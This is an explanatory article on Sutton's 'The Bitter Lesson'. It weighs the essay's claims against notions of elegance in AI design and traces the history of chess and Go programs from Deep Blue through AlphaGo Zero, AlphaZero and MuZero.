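# The Bitter Lesson as Evidence Against Elegance-Driven Design in AI Research

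## Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson"

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human understanding of the problem. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew it from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of just over a thousand words that he posted on his personal website on March 13, 2019. The phrase is now in everyday use. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the interviewer Sonya Huang said it may be the phrase she hears most often in meetings.

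Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him and Andrew Barto the 2024 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for that work (ACM, 2025). *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton is an interested party, because reinforcement learning is itself a general method. He also admitted in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that he had always rooted for simple basic principles.

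"The Bitter Lesson" addresses a dispute over whether people should build AI on their own understanding of a problem. To build a speech recogniser, for example, a team can program in what linguists know about words and sounds, or it can use a procedure that learns the regularities from recordings. Sutton told Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods, because they draw only on general principles, and systems filled with human knowledge "strong". Those labels now look ironic. Sutton lived through the period of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote explicit facts and rules for programs to reason with, and he told Sequoia Capital that the essay owed at least as much to that experience as to anything happening in 2019.

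### The concepts

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A thousand chips running for one day supply roughly as much compute as one chip running for a thousand days.

A general method is a procedure that works across many problems and improves as compute grows. Sutton names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. Search generates many candidate moves, plans or answers and keeps the best. A route planner, for example, compares thousands of routes across a city before returning one. Learning adjusts a system's internal numbers to fit data or to earn reward, as a spam filter does when users mark messages as junk. More compute lets a search examine more candidates and a learning system take in more examples, without anyone needing new ideas about the specific problem.

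Hand-built knowledge is any fact, rule, feature or strategy about a problem that people write into a system, such as the rule in a chess program that a rook is worth five pawns.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. Fitting a straight line to ten scattered measurements, for example, imposes a strong inductive bias, since infinitely many curves would pass closer to the points. Every learner needs some inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, derive this from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose, and that each will generalise better on some kinds of data than on others.

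Suppose a layer of an image-recognition network takes in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and produces a grid of the same size. If every input feeds every output, the layer has 10,000 × 10,000 adjustable weights, or a hundred million. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch, say three pixels by three, and applies the same nine weights at every position. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, explain that this saving assumes that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. People built these facts about images into the layer's design.

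Inductive bias and hand-built knowledge overlap. The nine shared weights are a small piece of hand-built knowledge. A general preference for small weights is also an inductive bias, but it contains hardly any knowledge of a particular problem. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", because a learner with a good assumption needs fewer examples. By that description, the dispute over human knowledge is partly about how much data and compute are available, since an assumption helps most when a team is short of both.

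### Four observations and their cause

Sutton rests the lesson on four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to put their own knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress along that path levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

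The essay's examples come from computer chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, the lesson is "bitter" because many researchers in each of these fields had not wanted the winning approach to win.

Sutton's criticism of hand-built knowledge concerns what happens later in a field's development. He accepts that it works, and that it works sooner than the alternatives. A fair comparison early on would favour it, and a researcher who followed the evidence available then would choose it.

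Sutton proposes an economic cause, the steady exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He presents this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers nevertheless plan most projects as if their available compute were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

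Suppose a piece of hand-built knowledge reduces the compute a task needs by a factor *k*, and the compute that a fixed budget buys grows by a factor *g* each year. A team without the knowledge can then match today's result for the same money after ln *k* / ln *g* years. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate (*g* = 1.49), a tenfold reduction (*k* = 10) gives a head start of just under six years. The head start is shorter if the other team's budget also grows. Compute for training the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the same reduction gives a head start of about seventeen months.

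The gap between 49% and fivefold matters for Sutton's explanation. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and only part of it to better hardware. It estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was in 2016, but in recent years higher spending has contributed more to the growth than Moore's law has. This makes little difference to the lesson itself, since general methods gain from additional compute whoever pays for it. But it makes the trend less secure, because training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year and no company can keep that up indefinitely.

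Some researchers who want more built-in structure also support the economic explanation. Battaglia and colleagues argue that AI needs explicit representations of objects and relations, but they explain the history much as Sutton does. They write that structured methods were vital in earlier decades partly because data and computing were expensive, and that once both became cheap, it was rational to trade efficiency for flexibility.

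### Why the two approaches conflict

Besides cheaper compute, Sutton's argument needs the premise that systems full of human knowledge make poorer use of additional compute. A team with a hand-built system can buy the new chips too. If its knowledge cut the compute it needed tenfold at every scale, that team would stay ahead permanently, and everyone would do best to combine knowledge with scale. There is a crossover point, an amount of compute at which the general method overtakes the one with built-in structure, only if the built-in structure makes additional compute less useful.

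Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other" but says that in practice they tend to, for three reasons. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other. They also become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Finally, building in human knowledge usually makes a method more complicated and so less able to benefit from extra computation.

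Limited time and psychological commitment concern people and laboratories, and a large enough organisation could pursue both approaches at once under different managers. Sutton is also tentative about the psychological reason, saying in the interview with Patel that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, but calling this speculation about the cause of something that has always happened. The third reason, complication, concerns the systems themselves and would apply whoever built them. Suppose a program contains several hundred rules that its programmers tuned against one another for a shallow search. When faster hardware permits a deeper search, some rules will duplicate what the search now finds unaided and others will contradict it, and someone has to review them all. The premise that hand-built systems waste additional compute rests mainly on this third reason, which the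 essay covers in a single sentence.

The lesson allows for ingenuity. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation and not with human input, and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". The lesson also doesn't count against systems with a narrow purpose. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson and distinguishes knowing a domain from specializing in one. As scaling progresses, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

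### The claim about minds

Near the end of the essay, Sutton argues as a second general point that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His examples are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which he considers part of an outside world whose complexity is endless. He says people should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

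Sutton still holds this position and has, if anything, sharpened it. In *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news report on a lecture at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Hu (胡, 2026) writes that Sutton considers even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics to be features of one particular world. In Hu's account, Sutton thinks an agent should start with actions, observations and rewards, and discover the rest.

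The claim about minds is stronger than the historical one. The four observations compare approaches by their results, so they could all be true even if a short, correct theory of vision existed and scaling succeeded before anyone worked it out. The claim about minds rules this out, because it denies that any simple account of their contents exists. It also does not depend on the price of chips or apply only to one period. The historical lesson, by contrast, would lose its cause if compute stopped growing, and Sutton told Patel that it is an empirical observation about one period that need not hold for the next seventy years.

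The shortcomings of particular simple accounts of chess or speech are a reason to distrust the next one, but they do not show that every such account must fail, and the essay does not supply the further evidence that claim needs. Its treatment of symmetry raises another difficulty. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, yet he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. A convolutional layer has a built-in symmetry, because shifting a pattern across the picture does not change how the layer treats it. Sutton could reply that so slight an assumption hardly counts, but then the boundary between a method and its contents is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much can be built in.

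Goyal and Bengio would draw the boundary elsewhere. They start from the hypothesis that a few principles could explain intelligence, which sounds close to Sutton's wish for a few general methods. But their proposed principles include assumptions about the world, such as that high-level variables play causal roles and that each depends directly on only a few others. Sutton would leave an agent to discover such things. Both sides want a simple foundation but disagree about whether it may include a description of the world, and the senses in which an AI system can be elegant depend largely on that difference.

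### Alignment

"The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods produce capable AI systems, and it does not mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its argument bears on alignment because a plan for making a system safe depends on what kind of system it is. Some researchers begin with a mathematical account of an agent and hope to arrive at a design with known parts, including a goal that people can inspect. If Sutton is right, the most capable systems will instead come from search and learning at scale, and nobody will have written in whatever goals they have. A safety method that relies on knowing where the designers put the goal would not work on those systems unless a similar structure forms during training and people learn to find it.

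## What "elegant" can mean for an AI system

The word "elegant" does not appear in "The Bitter Lesson", and simplicity counts both for and against a design there. Sutton describes the search-based approach that won at chess as the "simpler" one, yet he rejects simple accounts of what minds contain. The two positions are consistent, because a method can be simple while any accurate description of what it learns is long. People call an AI system elegant for at least five reasons:

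1. Economy of method: a few general principles do most of the work, as when one learning rule serves for speech, images and games.
2. Short description: someone can write down the problem, or the mind that solves it, briefly and in readable terms. A complete grammar of English on ten pages would qualify.
3. Human likeness: the system works the way people believe they themselves think.
4. Provability: the design lends itself to mathematical proof, so that people can establish facts about its behaviour without running it.
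5. Inspectable parts: people can look at a component and tell what it is for and what it contains.

Sutton favors a few general methods, search and learning. He criticizes attempts to find simple descriptions of minds and to make systems think like humans, warning against building in "how we think we think". He does not directly discuss provability or inspectable parts. If minds are as complex as he believes, their contents will be hard to read and hard to prove things about, but he does not draw that conclusion.

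Sutton's objection to human likeness applies only to people's beliefs about their own reasoning. He is willing to take lessons from how animals learn, and he told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton also doesn't object to giving a system parts. The agent he described to Patel has four: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what each action would lead to. This is a structured agent design, meaning an AI system made of parts with known roles. The design sets each part's role, but the agent learns the contents, so a designer who knows what the value function is for may still be unable to read it.

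### Weak and strong methods

The old terms "weak" and "strong" methods come from a trade-off between a method's generality, the range of problems it applies to, and its power, how efficiently it solves them. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wanted to make this trade-off precise. According to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, he hoped to show that every problem-solving method improves on "generate and test", which means proposing a candidate, checking it and trying again.

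A four-digit combination lock illustrates the trade-off. Trying all 10,000 codes will open any such lock. A thief who knows that the owner used a birthday needs at most 366 tries, but that knowledge may not help with the next lock. It also helps less if the thief has a machine that tests codes thirty times as fast.

Laird and Newell wrote in *A Universal Weak Method* (1983) that weak methods turn up throughout AI and may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. By then much of the field had moved away from such methods. Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert had declared in 1977 that AI had already gone through a paradigm shift, from search with little knowledge to programs with a great deal of it. Builders of expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, came to speak of a "Knowledge Principle", which held that a system performs well mainly because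 of specific knowledge about its domain, and that little of this knowledge carries over to other domains without losing most of its power.

They argued that a system should store what its searches find, because many searches take a lot of resources and storing the results takes few. Sutton's argument also compares resources, since search and learning keep getting cheaper while getting knowledge out of experts does not.

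Sutton told Patel in 2025 that the weak methods "have just totally won". He called the success of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, gratifying because "simple basic principles are winning the day". Both remarks are about economy of method. Weak methods could win whether or not the resulting systems are provable or readable, and several well-known systems have one kind of elegance without the others.

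### Five hard cases

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is Sutton's first example of the lesson. Its search was general and enormous, but it judged positions with thousands of hand-made features, so its method was only partly economical and it contained no short description of good chess. Its parts were fairly inspectable, since an engineer could look up what a given feature measured. It had little resemblance to a human player, and according to Sutton, the researchers who had favoured human knowledge complained that people did not play this way.

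AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, comes much closer to Sutton's ideal. Sutton told Patel that it improved on its predecessor, AlphaGo, by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. The method is economical, and the only description of the problem that people supplied was the rules of the game. Its parts have known roles. For example, one output of its neural network estimates who will win, but the reasons for that estimate are spread across millions of learned numbers. Sutton, who plays chess, was impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces and wait a long time for the positional benefit, but nobody had programmed this behavior into an identifiable part of the system.

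Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, went furthest in the opposite direction. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes the basic idea as encoding knowledge about the world in statements of logic and piecing them together to derive conclusions. For example, a program can deduce that Ann is older than Bob from the statements "every parent is older than their child" and "Ann is Bob's parent". Lenat's team wrote the statements by hand. Lenat (1995) dismissed machine learning and the automatic understanding of language as "free-lunch tactics" that the project had avoided, though they were to come later. The blogger mjtsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an account of the plan, in which Cyc would start to learn by reading texts and running its own experiments once people had entered enough knowledge.

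That stage never arrived. Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that the project took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over 40 years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That is about seven dollars a rule and 15,000 rules per person-year. At that rate, doubling the collection would take another 2,000 person-years, however cheap chips became.

The charge that researchers look for simple accounts of the mind fits Cyc poorly. Lenat agreed that common sense is vast and set out to write it all down. A person could read each statement and check each deduction, but the system as a whole was very far from a short description. Cyc better illustrates Sutton's complaint about AI that contains what people have discovered but cannot make discoveries of its own.

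AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It combines Solomonoff induction, a rule for predicting data by weighing every computer program that could have produced them, with sequential decision theory, which concerns choosing actions whose rewards may come much later. AIXI treats every program as a possible world. It scores a policy *p*, meaning a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of observations, as follows:

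V(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(*p*, *q*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced exactly what the agent has observed so far. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and R(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that policy *p* would collect if *q* were the real world. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. A 10-bit program that fits the evidence counts four times as much as a 12-bit program that also fits, so the formula favors simple explanations.

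No computer can carry this out exactly. To compute the sum, a machine must know which programs reproduce the agent's observations, and some programs run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, so the machine cannot always tell whether to leave out a program that is still running.

On paper, AIXI has economy of method, a short description and provability. It also follows much of Sutton's advice, since its formula consists of learning and planning and contains nothing about space or objects. But Sutton favours methods that turn more compute into better results, and no finite amount of compute is enough to run AIXI. Computable approximations exist, and one has learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. The proofs are also weaker than they first looked. Hutter had shown that no other agent does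 at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, including foolish ones, has this property.

The last case is a component, the activation function. Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies this function to the total, *x*. For decades the usual choice was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is simply max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

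The ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid, and it works better in deep networks because it shrinks the training signal less. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it at each layer by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers of sigmoids reduce the signal by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, unless large weights make up for it. The ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. Researchers replaced the sigmoid with the ReLU in most deep networks, and many recent models use smoother variants of it.

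The ReLU, max(*x*, 0), is economical and contains no knowledge of any particular problem, so the bitter lesson does not count against it. Its slope is undefined at zero, which makes it slightly less convenient for proofs than the sigmoid. Understanding the function brings a reader hardly any closer to understanding a network with millions of such units.

| | Economy of method | Short description | Human likeness | Provability | Inspectable parts |
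|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | In its search only | No | Little | In its search only | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Only of the rules | Little | Little | Roles but not contents |
| Cyc | No | No, readable but vast | Partly | Of single deductions | Yes |
| AIXI | Yes | Yes, of an ideal agent | No | Yes, with weak guarantees | Roles, in a system nobody can run |
| ReLU | Yes | Of the unit only | No | Slightly less than the sigmoid | The unit but not the network |

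### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers already disagreed about elegance in the mid-1970s, when Roger Schank, who worked on programs that process language, divided them into "neats" and "scruffies". Neats build on a single formal framework, such as logic or mathematical optimisation, and want to prove that their programs are correct. Scruffies combine whatever techniques seem useful, write much of the program by hand and test it until it works. Schank considered himself a scruffy because he represented common sense in large, shapeless networks of concepts, and he considered John McCarthy and others who worked with logic neats.

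Sutton's argument counts against some neats and some scruffies, because his division cuts across Schank's. Schank's concerns how researchers work, while Sutton's concerns where a system's knowledge comes from. McCarthy, a neat, and Schank, a scruffy, both wanted people to supply the knowledge, so they fall on the same side of Sutton's division. AIXI is a very neat design, yet it contains no hand-built knowledge of the world. Cyc was a scruffy project to collect facts, but it used logic, the neats' favourite tool.

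Deep learning is hard to place for a similar reason. Its principle is economical, but applying it can take a lot of scruffy work. In 2003 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described AI's turn to mathematical methods as the victory of the neats, but by 2021 they had changed their minds because deep networks need so much trial and error. Sutton likewise told Patel that nothing in current training algorithms makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers "fiddle with it" until they find a version that works.

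In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Marvin Minsky (1990), who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised symbolic researchers for worrying too early about consistency and proof, and neural-network researchers for trying to build learning systems with as little structure as possible. He thought both groups wanted to explain intelligence from the fewest possible assumptions, as physics explains matter, when they should have looked to biology. In his view, the brain's functions come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

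Minsky and Sutton agree that minds have no short description. Minsky concluded that designers must supply many kinds of representation and the machinery to manage them, whereas Sutton concludes that designers should leave all of that to learning. Minsky thought that weakly structured neural networks could not handle parsing or complex reasoning, but large language models now do both. He also warned that even a seemingly neutral architecture contains assumptions about which things are similar. That warning has held up better, and Goyal and Bengio make the same point about inductive bias.

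### Knowledge and specialization

Minsky's specialised subsystems raise the question of how many problems a single system should handle. This is easily confused with the question about hand-built knowledge, but a specialised system can learn what it knows, and a broad system can get its knowledge from people. AlphaZero's method was general, but each trained version played only one game. Cyc was meant to cover all of common sense, and people wrote it by hand.

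In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their co-authors defend specialization but not hand-built knowledge. They argue that a system with limited capacity does better on one task if it does not also have to serve unrelated ones, and that training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each when the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. Some large models already send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters, and they take this as a sign that apparent generality partly depends on specialization inside the model.

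Their main example shows that specialization is hard to separate from built-in knowledge in practice. They attribute the gains of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to "task-specific training and architectural choices". Training only on proteins is specialization, but choosing an architecture to suit proteins puts knowledge of proteins into the design.

### Hopes for a mathematical theory of intelligence

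Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much to start alignment research, long hoped for a mathematical theory of intelligence. That hope also inspired agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason. The kinds of elegance he hoped for were economy of method and provability, both of which Cyc lacked. He had criticised Cyc and the wider symbolic approach for years, though some practitioners see his hope as a repeat of the mistake behind Cyc. His own approach started from Bayesian probability, which specifies how strongly a system should believe something after seeing given evidence. Such a theory provides a rule for learning, and the system uses that rule to learn facts from observation.

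A simple spam filter shows the difference. Suppose the word "lottery" appears in 5% of spam messages and 0.1% of ordinary ones. When a Bayesian filter finds the word, it multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 50, and it does the same for every other word using that word's own ratio. The filter gets these numbers from old messages, so nobody had to write a theory of spam, and anyone can still read the numbers.

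The practitioners reply that this readability does not last. Unlike a word, a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing by itself, so a system that recognises objects has to combine thousands of pixels through large tables of learned numbers that nobody can interpret one at a time. A sound theory of learning could be true of such a system and still not give people parts they can inspect. If Yudkowsky was mistaken, his mistake was to expect the mathematics of learning to make the result understandable, which is different from Lenat's mistake.

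By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the ReLU to make a gloomier point about simplicity. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, and guessed that with it people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Without it, they would have to rely on complicated, fragile methods, the equivalent of sigmoids, on the first attempt where failure is fatal.

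The history of the ReLU supports his view that simple solutions often arrive late, and suggests why. Kunihiko Fukushima used the function in a vision network in 1969, so the idea was available for decades. But its advantage over the sigmoid grows with the number of layers, and researchers could see how much it mattered only once they had the data and compute to train deep networks. Before then, there was a respectable mathematical case for preferring the sigmoid's smooth curve.

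## Chess and Go

Chess and Go are the first two examples in "The Bitter Lesson", and they are among the easiest to check, because programs can play each other and we can count the wins. In both games, the players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck, so in principle a program could find the best move by following every line of play to the end.

### Search and position evaluation

If a game offers about *b* legal moves in each position and lasts about *d* moves, it can be played in roughly *b*^*d* ways. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives *b* as 35 and *d* as 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go, far too many for any computer to go through.

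A chess program therefore stops after a certain number of moves and estimates how good each resulting position is, which is called position evaluation. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. A technique called alpha-beta pruning lets it skip moves that cannot change the result. If the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level, and the first reply it examines to another move wins a rook for Black, it can skip Black's remaining replies to that move. At best, pruning reduces the number of positions examined to about its square root, which doubles the depth the program can reach.

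Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Counting each player's turn as a move, that is enough to look just under seven moves ahead in chess without pruning, and nearly fourteen with perfect pruning. In Go, 36 billion positions cover only about four moves without pruning.

Chess programs traditionally evaluated a position with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, as working this way. Its features covered the value of the pieces, their freedom to move, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the king, and its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. For example, if White is a pawn ahead (+1.0) and has both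 bishops (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.6), the evaluation is +0.7, a modest advantage.

Nobody managed to write a comparable sum for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, the game is so subtle that no scientist found heuristics that worked. The best Go programs before 2015 reached strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results.

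### Deep Blue

Deep Blue contained 480 custom chess chips. Its chief designer, Hsu (1999), recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the team first emphasised search speed, and that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an earlier type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster. This is very close to Sutton's account. But the designers came to suspect that speed alone would not be enough. Their previous machine, Deep Thought, played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in long matches, where a human opponent has time to find a program's weaknesses and keep exploiting them. For Deep Blue, they set out to build every evaluation term they could find in chess books into the chip, with room to add more.

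Deep Blue's evaluation had roughly 8,000 features. The scientist Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, quotes one of them from the designers' paper. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is more useful on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way. A crude program might give a bonus for an open file and nothing for a blocked one. Deep Blue's designers made an exception for a "levering" pawn, one that may be able to capture an enemy pawn. Because pawns capture diagonally, the capture would move the pawn to the next file and clear the rook's path. The program treated a levering pawn as semi-transparent and gave the rook about half the value of an open file.

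A deep enough search could find the capture without any such rule. But the benefit of an open file may not appear until twenty moves later, when a rook breaks into the opponent's position, and Deep Blue could not search everything to that depth. The feature gave Deep Blue some of strong players' knowledge of a position's distant consequences and took almost no computation. The designers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

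Sutton is right that search set Deep Blue apart from its rivals, but he leaves out the 8,000 features in its evaluation function. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems a better description. Deep Blue is good evidence that a program needs a great deal of search to beat a world champion at chess, but poor evidence that search can replace expert knowledge, since nobody ran the match without that knowledge.

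Sutton could answer that his lesson is about the long run, and that the hand-made features did eventually disappear from the best programs. Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson gives researchers little guidance. He admits he has no evidence, but guesses that a program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. A rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. Each chip could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do a little over one trillion, so it would have needed around four centuries to match nine hours of those chips running at full speed. The point at which learning could beat hand-made features at chess lay well beyond 1997, so IBM's team was right to hire grandmasters.

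### AlphaGo

AlphaGo used neural networks to supply the judgement about Go that nobody had been able to write down. Its policy network identified promising moves, so the search could skip most of the 250 or so alternatives, and its value network estimated who would win, so the search could stop early.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, it trained the value network to predict the winners of 30 million self-play games, taking one position from each. During a match, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

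People still contributed a lot to AlphaGo, which received hand-made features of the position as well as human games. Silver and colleagues found that the policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with all its features and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves. The difference is small, but they also found that small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength. At this stage, the network that had only imitated people also worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

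AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero and the self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor hand-made features. A single network took in the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves, and produced both a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it in a loop:

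1. Give the network random weights, so that it plays at random.
2. Have the program play games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, in which it explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them.
3. Record how often the simulations tried each move. These shares are the search probabilities, *π*.
4. Play the game to the end and record the winner as *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
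5. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities *p* come closer to *π* and its predicted result *v* comes closer to *z*.
6. Test the new network against the best one so far over 400 games. If it wins more than 55% of them, use it to generate the next games.

In each simulation, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N*(all) / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average result the move has led to so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N*(all) is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant that controls exploration. Take *c* = 1 and a position with 100 tries so far. A move with *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.2 and 60 tries scores 0.53. Another with *Q* = 0.45, *P* = 0.3 and only 9 tries scores 0.75, so the program explores that one next, even though its average result is lower.

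The adjustment in step 5 reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*′‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player won, the penalty is 0.9², or 0.81. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term mildly penalises large weights *θ*, with *c*′ setting the strength of the penalty.

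The loop's formulas contain nothing specific to Go. The loop works because a search usually picks better moves than the network that guides it. If the network gives a good move a probability of 20% and the search settles on it 60% of the time, training moves the network towards 60%. The next search starts from better estimates and finds stronger moves again.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on 4 of Google's chips against 48. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games alone. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. Sutton describes the same pattern over decades of AI research.

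AlphaGo Master offers the closest comparison for isolating the effect of human knowledge. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but was first trained on human games and kept the handmade features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The human knowledge did not help in the end, but it did not stop Master from becoming far stronger than any person.

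Much of the improvement came from better design. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues changed only the network, replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with a newer "residual" design and merging the policy and value networks into one. Each change added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. These were human ideas about how to learn, and one came from image recognition. They fit Sutton's later remark that AI needs fancy algorithms, so long as they scale.

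### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a few facts about Go. For example, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning, so DeepMind could make eight training examples from every position. Chess doesn't have this symmetry, since pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero stopped using the symmetry and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

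For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi champion Elmo, with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* notes that specialised programs had already worked well for chess and shogi, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

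AlphaZero beat Stockfish without relying on brute-force search. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and used its compute for training and for a slower, better evaluation of each position. Silver and colleagues also found that it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. This is direct evidence for the premise that systems full of human knowledge make poorer use of additional compute, though the two programs differed in their search method as well as in the source of their knowledge. The researchers acknowledged that some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, but DeepMind left them out to test a pure approach.

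AlphaZero was programmed with the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three uses with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the three functions that make up this model. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts good moves and the eventual result from a hidden state. Training rewards accurate predictions and does not require the hidden state to resemble a board.

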